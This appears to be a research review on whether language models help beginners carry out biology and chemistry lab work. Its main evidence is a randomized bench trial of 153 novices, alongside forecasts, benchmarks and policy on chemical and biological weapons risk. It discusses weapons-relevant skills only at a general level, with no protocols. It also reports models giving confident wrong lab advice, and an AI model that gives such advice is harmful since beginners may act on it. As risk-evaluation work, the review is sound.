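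The researchers' observations may be more useful than their measurements. In early try-outs, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with voice and camera features, and its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. The volunteers also found the voice and camera distracting and went back to written instructions. The red-button problem seemed to go away with ChatGPT o1, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, notes that a confident error like this can waste hours in a laboratory. A beginner, unlike a technician, might not see at once that the advice was wrong and might wonder whether she was at the wrong machine.

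### A trial with 153 beginners

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the larger trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues accepted only people with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects, so they were beginners at the bench but not typical members of the public. Most of them took a nonverbal reasoning test at the end and averaged about 115, which is higher than roughly five in six people in the general population would score.

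The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests. The second group had search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific papers, but the researchers blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. Nobody in either group could ask another person for help, online or in the room. Everyone took a four-hour course on using models before learning which group they were in.

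Participants then had 156 hours, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, to attempt five tasks. The warm-up was measuring small volumes of liquid accurately. Three "core" tasks followed: keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that laboratories use as a tool. These three represent the main skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The last task was measuring an amount of RNA, a molecule related to DNA. The researchers gave participants a goal for each task and a list of available materials, some of them irrelevant, but no protocol. Participants could try each task as often as they liked.

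Hong and colleagues took unusual care to keep their expectations from influencing the results. They pre-registered the trial, recording which outcome would be the main one before it began. They also blinded the scoring. Participants worked under pseudonyms, and two couriers who played no part in the scoring collected the samples and shuffled them so that the groups were mixed. The participants knew whether they had a model, which is unavoidable in a trial like this and could have affected how hard they tried.

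After the trial, the researchers cut the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of the original because they had given participants too little material to reach the original mark. They were still blinded to who had been in which group, so they could not have picked a pass mark that favoured the models.

### Few people finished the core tasks

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent).

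The P value for this comparison is 0.759. Hong and colleagues tested only for a benefit, so this means that if models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the model group about 76 per cent of the time. The trial therefore provides no evidence that models helped people finish. The 76 per cent is not the probability that models don't help, which a P value can't provide.

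Active Site points out that, with only nine successes in total, one or two people can change the result. Two more successes in the model group would have put that group ahead by six to five.

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 trials, runs from a fall of 9.9 percentage points to a rise of 6.9. The study could easily have missed a modest benefit, but a large one is hard to reconcile with this interval. Before the results came out, subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) had expected a large benefit, predicting success rates of 12 per cent without models and 27 per cent with them. Hong and colleagues had planned for an even bigger gap of almost 22 points.

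According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results. They saw one another's forecasts at the same time, so it is unclear how much of this change came from the trial.

### Results on the separate tasks

| Task | Succeeded with models (of 77) | Succeeded with internet only (of 76) | Risk ratio | P value |
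|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) | 1.05 | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | 0.85 | 0.752 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | 1.54 | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | 1.58 | 0.290 |

The model group did better on four of the five tasks. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the group would do better on at least four about 19 per cent of the time if each task were decided by a fair coin toss.

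The best evidence of a benefit comes from cell culture, where 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. Chance alone would produce a lead at least this large about 6 per cent of the time. That is just above the usual 5 per cent cutoff, but a P value of 0.059 is almost as much evidence as one of 0.049. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, with a P value of 0.025. Leaving out people who quit can distort a comparison, but the two groups lost similar numbers, 13 with models and 12 without. A bigger reason for caution is that the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, which made a striking result more likely to occur by chance.

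People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average (P = 0.02), and the typical successful participant needed three attempts, compared with four in the internet group. Half of the model group had succeeded by about day 31, and half of the internet group by about day 45. Some of the six-day difference comes from the larger number of successes in the model group, because the average treats people who never succeeded as if they had taken the whole 53 days. Participants were also working on several tasks at once, and some may have finished cell culture sooner because they spent more of their time on it.

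These results don't fit the expectation that models would help with thinking but not with hands-on work. Cell culture depends on keeping everything sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, and scientists usually learn it from a mentor. In DNA assembly, much of the work happens on a computer. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that models would raise the success rate by 5 points in cell culture and by 27 points in DNA assembly. Instead, it rose by about 14 points in cell culture and fell by about 3 in DNA assembly. Wrong advice from the models probably explains some of the shortfall in DNA assembly, as Rodriguez and colleagues argue from the transcripts.

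These results don't show that the models taught people somatic skill. Participants had little trouble getting step-by-step instructions for cell culture from the models, and clearer instructions might have left them more time to practise. They could also watch other people do the work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. It's plausible that videos showed people how to move their hands, while models supplied some of the relational know-how, such as what to do next and why.

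Over half of the internet group (55 per cent) learned cell culture without a model or a teacher. Hong and colleagues call this much higher than they anticipated, although they used a figure of 53 per cent in planning the study. The result fits the SecureBio scientists' estimate that beginners can pick up basic laboratory techniques in weeks. For this skill, the tacit knowledge barrier was already fairly low for a capable student with a stocked laboratory and an internet connection.

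Natural ability mattered about as much as access to models. In cell culture, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on reasoning, a fairly ordinary difference between two participants, had nearly double the odds of success, while those with access to models had about 1.8 times the odds. Prior biology experience made no clear difference to how much models helped, but almost everyone had so little experience that the trial could hardly have detected such an effect.

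Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models came to think the models were helping them less, while participants without models became more convinced that they were missing out.

### Combining the five tasks

Because so few people succeeded at the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also analysed all five tasks together. Their method assumes that models have somewhat similar effects on different tasks, and uses the data to estimate how similar. It then moves the least certain results towards the others. For example, if beginners with a chatbot did a little better at four kinds of bread but a little worse at brioche, which hardly anyone gets right, the brioche result may be partly bad luck, so the method would move it towards the other four.

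The combined estimate is that people with models succeed 1.42 times as often on a typical task of this kind as people with only the internet. If 20 in 100 would succeed with the internet alone, about 28 would succeed with models. The 95 per cent credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, so if the method's assumptions are right, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true ratio lies in that range. In this example, that would be 15 to 52 successes in 100 with models. The probability that models help at all is 85.5 per cent.

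The 1.42 figure is a prediction for a similar task that nobody in the trial attempted. For the core sequence, the same method gives 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, even though the raw ratio was 0.79. The estimate is above 1 because it uses everyone's results on the separate tasks, where the model group usually did better, and not only the results of the nine people who completed all three core tasks. Whether this improves the estimate depends on how well results on one task predict results on another. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the outcomes they chose in advance.

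### Getting further without finishing

To measure partial progress, the researchers divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, from starting each task to completing it, and counted how many people reached each step. The model group was ahead at 21 of them, all but the last step in assembling DNA.

This is weaker evidence than 21 independent wins would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. A group that gets more people started will therefore tend to stay ahead for several steps. Hong and colleagues analysed how far each person got and estimated an 81 to 96 per cent probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

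Each task also had one halfway goal, set before the trial. A larger share of the model group than of the internet group reached this goal in three of the tasks. In the fourth, virus production, the shares were almost the same, at 13.0 per cent of the model group and 13.2 per cent of the internet group. The largest relative difference was in measuring RNA, where 18 per cent of the model group and 9 per cent of the internet group reached the goal.

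So models probably helped people begin and make progress. With another two months, the people who were further along might have finished, or both groups might have got stuck at the same difficult step, in which case the early lead would have mattered very little.

### What the trial left out

Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, deliberately leaving out the tasks of obtaining materials and setting up a workplace. They also made the DNA task simpler than usual.

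For safety, the researchers also kept the tasks separate. Nobody carried the product of one task into the next, and the researchers supplied fresh materials for virus production, so a poor result in one task could not spoil the next. The nine people who completed the core sequence had therefore passed three tests of skill, but they had not carried out a project from start to finish. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that the stages of a weapons project are hard to fit together remains untested.

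In other ways, the trial was harder than real life. Participants could not study at home, ask a knowledgeable friend or carry on after the eighth week. They were paid an hourly wage and a completion bonus, and a person with a strong private motive might be more persistent. For these reasons, the success rates of 5 and 7 per cent do not estimate a real novice's chance of success. The comparison between the groups is more reliable than either rate, but only for the parts of the work the trial included. Models might help more with the parts it left out, because they are good at planning, or less, because the teams that tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on paper found it least helpful with acquisition and production.

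### Trials since then

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has also studied novices at the bench. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, a news article on AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, quotes AISI as finding that novices with a model "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks". This is compatible with the Cambridge results, but some novices there also succeeded at hard tasks without a model, so a claim of uplift needs the success rates of both groups. The article also reports that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for a difficult virology procedure. AISI checked the protocols in a real laboratory, but the figure measures novices' success at writing protocols, not their ability to carry them out.

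No one seems to have published a bench trial of novices using 2026 models. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still wrote about such trials as something for the future, and a September review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed. The Cambridge results are therefore the best available, but they come from tests of models more than a year old, and newer models score higher on the Virology Capabilities Test.

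Bench trials are slow compared with the pace of model releases. One of the trial's authors, writing for the AI testing organisation METR (2026), notes that four new frontier models came out during the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The author thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money, and would like a new trial about every six months.

There also appears to be no public bench trial comparing trained scientists with and without a model. METR argues for starting such trials now, although experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the work is new. The results could be quite different from those for novices. A trained biologist who already knows how to keep cells alive would have gained little from the help that benefited the novices most, but might have gained much more from the models when assembling DNA.

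## Why did the largest laboratory trial find so little difference?

In the Cambridge trial, very few people in either group completed the three core tasks, and people with models completed them no more often than people without. These two surprising results may have different causes. A problem that affected both groups, such as faulty equipment, could explain why so few people finished, but it wouldn't explain why the models made no measurable difference. Perhaps the models gave bad advice about the problem, or participants never mentioned it to them, or the models helped a little but too few people finished for the trial to detect it.

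The trial may have found little difference for several reasons, and more than one can be true. The beginners may have lacked hands-on skill that no model could supply. The models may have given wrong advice, or the beginners may have failed to get information the models could have provided. The models may also have helped, but the trial was too small to detect the effect.

### Too few successes to compare

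A trial's power is its chance of producing a statistically significant result when a real effect of a given size exists. Hong and colleagues planned for 90 per cent power, assuming that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group would complete the core tasks. Their guess about cell culture was close for the internet group, but they expected 58.5 per cent of that group to assemble the DNA and 42 per cent to produce the harmless virus. Only 18 per cent assembled the DNA, and only 12 per cent produced the virus.

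With so few successes, the trial had much less power than planned. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about 36 per cent power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73 per cent to detect an odds ratio of 3. An odds ratio of 2 would mean that about 12 per cent of the model group finished, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group. If models had really almost doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would have failed to detect it nearly two times out of three. Detecting such an effect 90 per cent of the time would take more than 400 people in each group.

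DNA assembly limited the main result even further. Only 12 people in the model group managed it, so only 12 would have completed all three core tasks even if they had all succeeded with the cells and the virus. Five people in the internet group completed all three, so the model group would have needed 13 to reach significance on the trial's own test.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that differences are easier to detect when success rates are closer to 50%. Cell culture was the only core task with success rates near 50%, and it also produced the best evidence that models helped.

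Low statistical power can hide a modest benefit, but it is a poor explanation for why the trial didn't find the large gain that Hong and colleagues had planned for, because that gain lies well outside their confidence interval. Something else must have kept the models from helping as much as people expected.

### How much was hands-on skill to blame?

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, some people took the result as confirmation that tacit knowledge matters, while others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough yet.

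The popularity of YouTube supports the first view. Both groups rated it above any single model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches sterile technique, or what healthy cells look like, better than text does. In the internet group, people who searched YouTube more tended to do better at cell culture, though the link was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.057).

The ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because participants divided their time among models from three companies. OpenAI's models accounted for about 42 per cent of the text, Google's for 33 per cent and Anthropic's for 26 per cent. Participants could therefore have rated YouTube above each model even if they found the models more useful as a group. Participants with models also spent more time on them than on any single website.

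Success also seems to have depended on personal traits that helped with more than one task. Across the two groups, nine people succeeded at both DNA assembly and virus production, compared with the four or so expected if success at one were unrelated to success at the other. People who left early explain a little of this difference, because they failed at nearly everything. Dexterity, persistence and reasoning ability could all explain the rest, but of these the trial measured only reasoning.

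The cell culture results are the main evidence against the idea that a lack of hands-on skill explains the small difference. Cell culture relies more on careful handling and less on computer work than DNA assembly does, yet beginners did far better at it, even without a model.

Specialists had expected the work to be easier for beginners than it was. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results came out. The typical virologist predicted that 30 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group would finish. The typical superforecaster predicted 8 and 16 per cent, much closer to the actual 6.6 and 5.2 per cent. With so few virologists, the gap between their predictions and the superforecasters' could be due to chance, but it fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's observation that experts forget how much they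 know.

### Where DNA assembly went wrong

Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the trial's records, laboratory notebooks and chat transcripts to find out why the models hadn't helped more. They focused on a part of DNA assembly done entirely on a computer. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a bank and work out which method would join them. If they chose wrongly, the experiment would fail even if they did the lab work well.

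This choice looked easy in the original analysis. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and Hong and colleagues counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. Only 12 went on to succeed, so nearly four in five of those 56 appeared to have failed in the lab work.

But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right, so they could have a right piece and still use a wrong one. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked the notebooks to see which pieces each person used in their last attempt. Their figures imply the following breakdown.

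| What happened to the 77 people with models | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 | 22% |
| Used the wrong pieces | 27 | 35% |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 | 5% |
| Used a workable approach but did not succeed | 17 | 22% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 16% |

Among the 48 people who requested materials and then failed, 31 had chosen the wrong pieces or method. That left only 29 people who had used an approach that could have worked, 12 of whom succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on step may therefore have been as high as 41 per cent, compared with the 21 per cent that the first count implied.

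The figure of 41 per cent may be too high for beginners in general. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose wrongly might also have failed at the bench if they had chosen correctly. Counting only the last attempt could also hide some failures of technique, because someone who started with the right pieces, handled them badly and then switched to the wrong ones would count as having chosen wrongly. Of the 29 people with a workable approach, 17 still didn't succeed, so hands-on skill probably remained an obstacle for many.

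It is also hard to know how many of the wrong choices the models caused. The transcripts contain a lot of bad advice, and Hong and colleagues also found that models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with access to models submitted their first requests sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to ask for the correct materials. This comparison uses the same generous definition of "correct" as the original count.

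Bad advice from the models better explains why they gave no advantage than why so few people succeeded. Only 18 per cent of the internet group, who had no models, assembled the DNA, so other things must have held people back too. Choosing the pieces is the sort of problem where a model should help most, because the user needs no skill to act on a correct answer. If the model's answer is often wrong, its user is about as well off as someone without a model.

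The reanalysis has other weaknesses. It covers one part of one task, and Rodriguez and colleagues already knew the trial's results when they recounted the outcomes. SecureBio also has a position in this debate. In a SecureBio piece nine days earlier, Jia and colleagues argued that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak barrier, and Nelly Mak is an author of both pieces. Still, the recount depends on a simple distinction between what people requested and what they used, and what they used is clearly the better measure of whether they had solved the problem.

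### Have newer models stopped making these mistakes?

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes found in the transcripts. In their illustrated example, a model from mid-2025 recommends the wrong pieces and the wrong method, while a 2026 model gets both right. This is good evidence that the advice on this problem has improved, but not that more people would succeed with it, because no published trial has yet tested beginners using the new advice in the lab.

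Current models still have trouble planning a complete job of this kind. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether they can design a whole DNA assembly project and write a protocol that would work. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed the protocol tasks 27 per cent of the time, and it failed 14 of the 50 on all ten attempts. The models tended to skip checks that an experienced molecular biologist makes routinely, and they rarely failed for lack of basic knowledge.

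These results are compatible with those of Rodriguez and colleagues, because the trial used a simplified version of the task. But they suggest that the improvement may not extend to harder projects, where a beginner would struggle to make the missing checks.

*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of reasoning about real laboratory protocols, found a similar weakness. Models did comparatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence, but worse when a task required tacit knowledge or a sense of which approach an expert would consider best.

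### Did users get the best out of the models?

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's authors, notes in an essay for METR that a trial like this measures the model's ability together with people's ability to use it. A model that can give the right answer might still be little help to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask.

Zhang and colleagues had already seen signs of this in tests on a computer, where novices with access to o3 scored well below o3 alone. In the Cambridge trial, some participants hardly used the models, while the heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens, or fragments of text. About 40 per cent of participants never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped a model judge whether cells looked healthy. The true share may be lower, because Hong and colleagues could count images sent to OpenAI's and Google's models but not to Claude.

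However, people who used the models more did not clearly do better. In cell culture, the only task with enough successes for this analysis, each one-standard-deviation increase in use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, so the data fit anything from a moderate disadvantage to a large advantage. For uploaded images, the odds ratio was 0.95 (interval 0.59 to 1.52).

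This is evidence against the idea that participants only needed to use the models more, but it is weaker evidence about whether they needed to use them better. Someone whose cells keep dying will probably ask more questions than someone whose cells are thriving, so heavy use can be a sign of trouble. Token counts also don't distinguish a precise question from a long, confused conversation. Participants were trained in using models, but the training included no examples specific to the tasks.

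It is also hard to tell whether a mistake came from bad advice or a bad question. If a beginner doesn't mention that her kitchen is cold and the model attributes her heavy bread to the flour, a fuller question might have prevented the mistake, but so might a better model that asked about the kitchen. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of mid-2025 handled low-quality prompts much worse than those of 2026 do. If so, newer models should be more useful to beginners even if beginners' questions haven't improved.

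Reilly and colleagues tried one-sentence hints in LabBench, and the results suggest that even a very recent model may depend on its user to point out what matters. A beginner may now get a good answer to a vague question about a fairly standard procedure, but may still not know which detail to mention when facing an unusual decision.

### What each explanation predicts

Repeating the trial with current models would help to separate these explanations, because they predict different results.

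| Explanation | Prediction for a repeat with 2026 models |
|---|---|
| Hands-on skill was the bottleneck | More people choose the right materials and method, but most still fail at the bench |
| The models gave wrong advice | The model group pulls ahead in DNA assembly, mainly because more people choose correctly |
| Users failed to draw out what the models knew | Coaching people in how to use the models helps a lot, while a newer model helps only if it copes better with poor questions |
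| The trial was too small | The model group again has a modest lead on most tasks, which becomes clear only with many more people |

By a rough calculation, better advice could have enabled 32 per cent of the people with models to assemble the DNA, compared with 18 per cent of the internet group. This assumes that all 60 people who requested materials would have used a workable approach and that 41 per cent of them would then have succeeded, which is about 25 of the 77 people with models. The estimate is probably optimistic, since the people who chose an unworkable approach may also have been less skilled at laboratory work.

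Even then, a repeat of the trial could show a large improvement in DNA assembly but no significant difference in the number of people who completed all three tasks. Only 14 people with models produced the virus, so at most 14 could have completed all three unless the models also helped more with virus production.

The forecasters expect little change. After seeing the trial's results, their median prediction was that 7 per cent of the model group would finish in a 2026 repeat and 11 per cent in a 2030 repeat, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. They made these predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues published the reanalysis, and they may have been too cautious after overestimating the models the first time. In a trial of the same size, a 7 per cent success rate would be indistinguishable from the 2025 result.

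Research on how quickly findings about language models go out of date points the other way. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models. By September 2026, 44 per cent no longer held and another 34 per cent had weakened. Many of those that no longer held had reported failures of ability, such as making up references. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that recent gains in biology were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risk.

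Wrong advice about DNA is the same sort of failure, so that part of the Cambridge result may already be out of date. Clumsiness at the bench is different, because a new model doesn't improve anyone's manual skill. The more the 2025 result was due to the models' mistakes, the less it applies to the models people use now. So far, the best-documented reason the models did poorly is that they didn't help people choose correctly in DNA assembly, which is also the problem newer models seem most likely to have changed.

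### Were beginners the right people to study?

Righetti argues in an essay for METR that the trial was worth running even though it leaves much unsettled. Experts had disagreed widely about what beginners could do with the internet alone, and the trial provides a figure to compare with later results. If a future trial found that models raised success by 15 percentage points, for example, people could better judge what that meant for security.

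Righetti also warns against relying on such trials alone. They may overestimate a model's real-world effect, but they may also underestimate it, since people need time to learn to use a new model and developers may need months to build useful tools around it. Companies should therefore have working safeguards ready before a trial finds that they need them. Trials that report months after a release are acceptable only if the company can still tighten its safeguards, which it can't do once anyone can download the model.

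Some critics have a more basic objection, that beginners are the wrong people to study. Someone with training asks better questions and notices more mistakes, so a model is likely to become dangerous in a trained person's hands first. On this view, a trial with beginners would reveal the danger too late. Hong and colleagues suggest that differences in expertise may explain why their results were less impressive than those of projects in which AI worked with trained researchers.

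The usual reply is that there are many more beginners. Suppose that one person in a million wants to cause mass harm, and that this rate is the same for biologists as for everyone else. In a country of 300 million people, that would be 300 people. Among 200,000 biologists with PhDs, it would be 0.2 on average. A biologist would have to be more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed for biologists as a group to pose the greater danger.

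On the trial's core tasks, a biologist who never failed would be only about 15 times as likely to succeed as a beginner with the internet. But a beginner's chance of making a complete weapon might be so close to zero that the ratio is far above 1,500. The argument from numbers therefore depends on how much of the work beginners can do, which the trial was meant to measure. That argument also leaves out biology graduates, who are numerous and partly trained, and may be the most important group to study next.

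The forecasters thought that results for beginners were somewhat relevant to the wider danger. Before they saw the trial's results, their median estimate was a 0.3 per cent chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, including one caused by a laboratory accident, that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Afterwards, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to imagine a repeat in which 25 per cent of people with models finished, compared with 5 per cent of those without, their median estimate rose to 0.7 per cent. They therefore thought a fivefold improvement among beginners would roughly double the risk, presumably because much of the risk comes from accidents and from people who already have laboratory experience.

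## Does the evidence from biology carry over to chemistry?

Nearly all the public trials that compare people with and without a language model concern biology. Gupta and colleagues note that the early controlled trials focused on biology, and the two bench trials, at Los Alamos and in Cambridge, used only biological tasks. No public trial appears to have compared people doing chemistry at the bench with and without a model. The available evidence about people doing chemistry with models comes from plans on paper and from a few experts who tried the models.

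Two cases, neither involving a language model, suggest that missing know-how may be a lower barrier in chemistry than in biology. Aum Shinrikyo made a working chemical weapon but no biological one, and the lone extremist whom Brent and McKelvey studied taught himself chemistry.

### How the two kinds of work differ

No study seems to have measured how beginners learn chemistry compared with biology. The contrasts below are general, and both fields have exceptions.

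| | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a result | Often minutes to a day | Often days or weeks, because cells have to grow |
| Repeatability | A pure substance behaves the same way each time, but impurities and batch size matter | Living cells vary, change and die |
| Safe handling | Fire, fumes and burns can injure someone at once | Infection or contamination may go unnoticed for days |
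| Control of materials | A treaty body inspects sites that handle listed chemicals | Countries have their own controls, but no international inspectorate exists |
| How harm grows | With the amount released | A contagious disease can spread far beyond the first people infected |

Faster results should make a model's advice more useful. Cell culture in the Cambridge trial usually took several attempts over a few weeks, but someone whose experiment finishes in an afternoon could make four attempts in a week and get new advice after each one. Chemists also get many of their results from instruments, as graphs and numbers, which are easier to pass on to a model than the look of healthy cells. But the user needs the instrument and has to prepare the sample properly.

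Trial and error is a worse way to learn when an error can put the learner in hospital. A model's confident mistakes are also more dangerous then, because the user may not get a chance to report that the advice was wrong.

Making a larger batch of a chemical requires know-how of its own. If a cook doubles every dimension of a pan of jam, the pan holds eight times as much jam but has only four times the surface through which to lose heat. The jam stays hot for longer, and the timings in the recipe no longer work. The harm a chemical can do depends on how much of it there is, so a beginner's success with a tiny sample is weaker evidence of danger than the same success with a contagious organism, which multiplies by itself.

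### Chemistry plans on paper

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, used the same trial design for chemistry and biology, so their study is the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two fields. In the chemistry part, 137 people who had taken a chemistry course but had no degree in the subject wrote plans while playing the role of attackers. An unreleased model was available to 45 of them from the start, and 47 had only a search engine. The other 45 planned with a search engine on one day and revised their plans with the model on another. Experts graded the science and the practical side of each plan separately, without knowing who had used the model.

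The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if the gain was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. Neither chemistry nor biology met this standard. In chemistry, the model did not detectably improve the science in people's plans, but the practical side did improve when people revised their plans with the model.

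That practical improvement may have little to do with the model. Most people who reread a plan the next day would probably find something to fix. Nobody in the trial revised a plan without the model, so the trial can't separate the model's help from the benefit of a second day's work.

The experts rated the model's teaching of the science as expert-level in 69 per cent of cases in chemistry, compared with 19 per cent in biology. Different experts judged each field, so some of that gap may be because the biologists were stricter. Even so, the model apparently taught chemistry well but gave its users no measurable advantage over people with a search engine. The search engine may have led people to equally good explanations, or the model's users may have been unable to turn good explanations into better plans. The study could also have missed a small gain.

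In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5, by contrast, non-experts in chemistry did better with the model than with the internet alone. The two companies tested different models in different ways, so both results may be right.

Experts disagree about how useful a model is in chemistry. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, specialists rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0, meaning it offered nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search. An average of three such scores would mean little, but the spread suggests that the benefit depends heavily on who is asking and what they ask.

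### Tests of chemical knowledge

AISI has written more than 280 open-ended questions in each field, on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. Experts with PhDs or similar experience scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. By late 2025, the best models scored about 60 per cent higher than the biology experts, which implies a score of about 61 per cent. AISI described chemistry as "quickly catching up".

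Part of the difference may arise because the chemists scored higher than the biologists. A model that got 61 per cent on both tests would score 60 per cent higher than the biologists but only 27 per cent higher than the chemists.

On the troubleshooting questions, the chemists scored 38 per cent and the biologists 44. AISI found that every leading model it tested now beats the experts at troubleshooting, the best by almost 90 per cent. It calculated that lead from the biologists' score, so the figure is not evidence about chemistry. AISI also names chemistry protocols as an example of the longer tasks it sets, but its published protocol results, including those it checked in a real laboratory, are for biology.

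Newer models do well on written chemistry. Anthropic tests them on predicting reaction products, planning how to make a molecule in several steps, and working out a molecule's structure from instrument data. Mythos 5.1 scored 69.2 per cent, compared with 43.2 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic gives no score for human chemists, so the results don't show how the models compare with them.

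*ChemDeduce* (2026) comes closer to practical work. The model has to identify an unknown chemical by running experiments in a simulated laboratory with a library of 200 samples. But the simulation is in text, so the model receives each observation in words, whereas someone at a real bench has to notice that a liquid has turned slightly cloudy and realise that it matters.

### How GPT-5.4 helped improve a reaction

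OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) provides the best evidence that a model can contribute to real chemistry. OpenAI worked with Molecule.one, a company whose AI system, Maria, runs a laboratory that can carry out thousands of very small reactions. They gave the general-purpose model GPT-5.4 the open-ended goal of improving one of several important types of reaction.

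The most successful proposal concerned a difficult version of Chan–Lam coupling, which chemists use to form a kind of bond common in medicines. GPT-5.4 suggested an additive that the chemists found surprising. Over two rounds of experiments, the average yield (the share of the possible product that a reaction produces) rose from 16.6 to 25.2 per cent, and the share of reactions yielding more than 30 per cent rose from 15.6 to 37.5 per cent. Chemists then repeated 14 of the combinations by hand on a larger scale. The additive raised the yield in 11 of them and more than doubled it in eight.

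Much of the skill came from the chemists and Maria rather than GPT-5.4. Chemists wrote the prompts that steered GPT-5.4 and graded its ideas. The system generated and ranked thousands of proposals, and the chemists chose four of the highest-ranked to test. Maria turned the chosen plans into detailed instructions, ran the experiments and analysed the raw data before the results went to GPT-5.4. The chemists also helped prepare materials and corrected the plans. Their largest correction was to rule out a solvent they feared would react with some of the other ingredients. An experienced chemist might spot that risk immediately, but a beginner would probably have followed the plan as written.

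The equipment mattered at least as much. The laboratory ran 10,080 reactions for this one proposal, which would take a chemist running three a day, every day, more than nine years. Experienced chemists have a feel for which conditions are worth trying, but a laboratory that can try thousands of combinations has less need of it. Like the beginner's marked glass of dough, the equipment makes up for a missing skill instead of teaching it, but it is far more expensive.

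Laboratory tests supported three of the four proposals that the chemists selected, so GPT-5.4's ideas were worth testing. The project involved no beginners, and it didn't measure uplift because no comparison team used the same laboratory without GPT-5.4. OpenAI says the work doesn't show that AI can run a chemistry research programme independently. It also says the work isn't evidence that AI helps with harmful applications, which the project didn't test.

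### How institutions treat chemical risk

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty that bans such weapons. In its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a working group of 15 experts argues that highly toxic chemicals have historically been hard to produce illegally because the work requires extensive tacit knowledge, meaning experience in troubleshooting, improving and scaling up a process. The group also lists access to materials, specialised equipment and supply chains as barriers.

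The group thinks AI tools can now lower the technical barriers to planning how to make a chemical, and that automated laboratories may reduce the need for tacit expertise. It based these views on published research and expert presentations. Its claim about planning fits the models' scores on written chemistry. The group ran no trials of its own, so it did not test whether a beginner could carry out such a plan.

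The OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. The group therefore recommends that the OPCW monitor AI, build relationships with AI developers and chemistry software companies, and help governments recognise signs of misuse. These recommendations are advice to the OPCW, not a decision by its member states.

AI companies tend to consider chemical and biological weapons together. OpenAI's safety framework covers risks in both fields, and Anthropic has two thresholds that apply to both. The lower one concerns helping people with basic technical training, and the higher one concerns replacing rare experts. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached only the lower threshold, and has concluded that the newer Claude Opus 5.5 does not reach the higher one.

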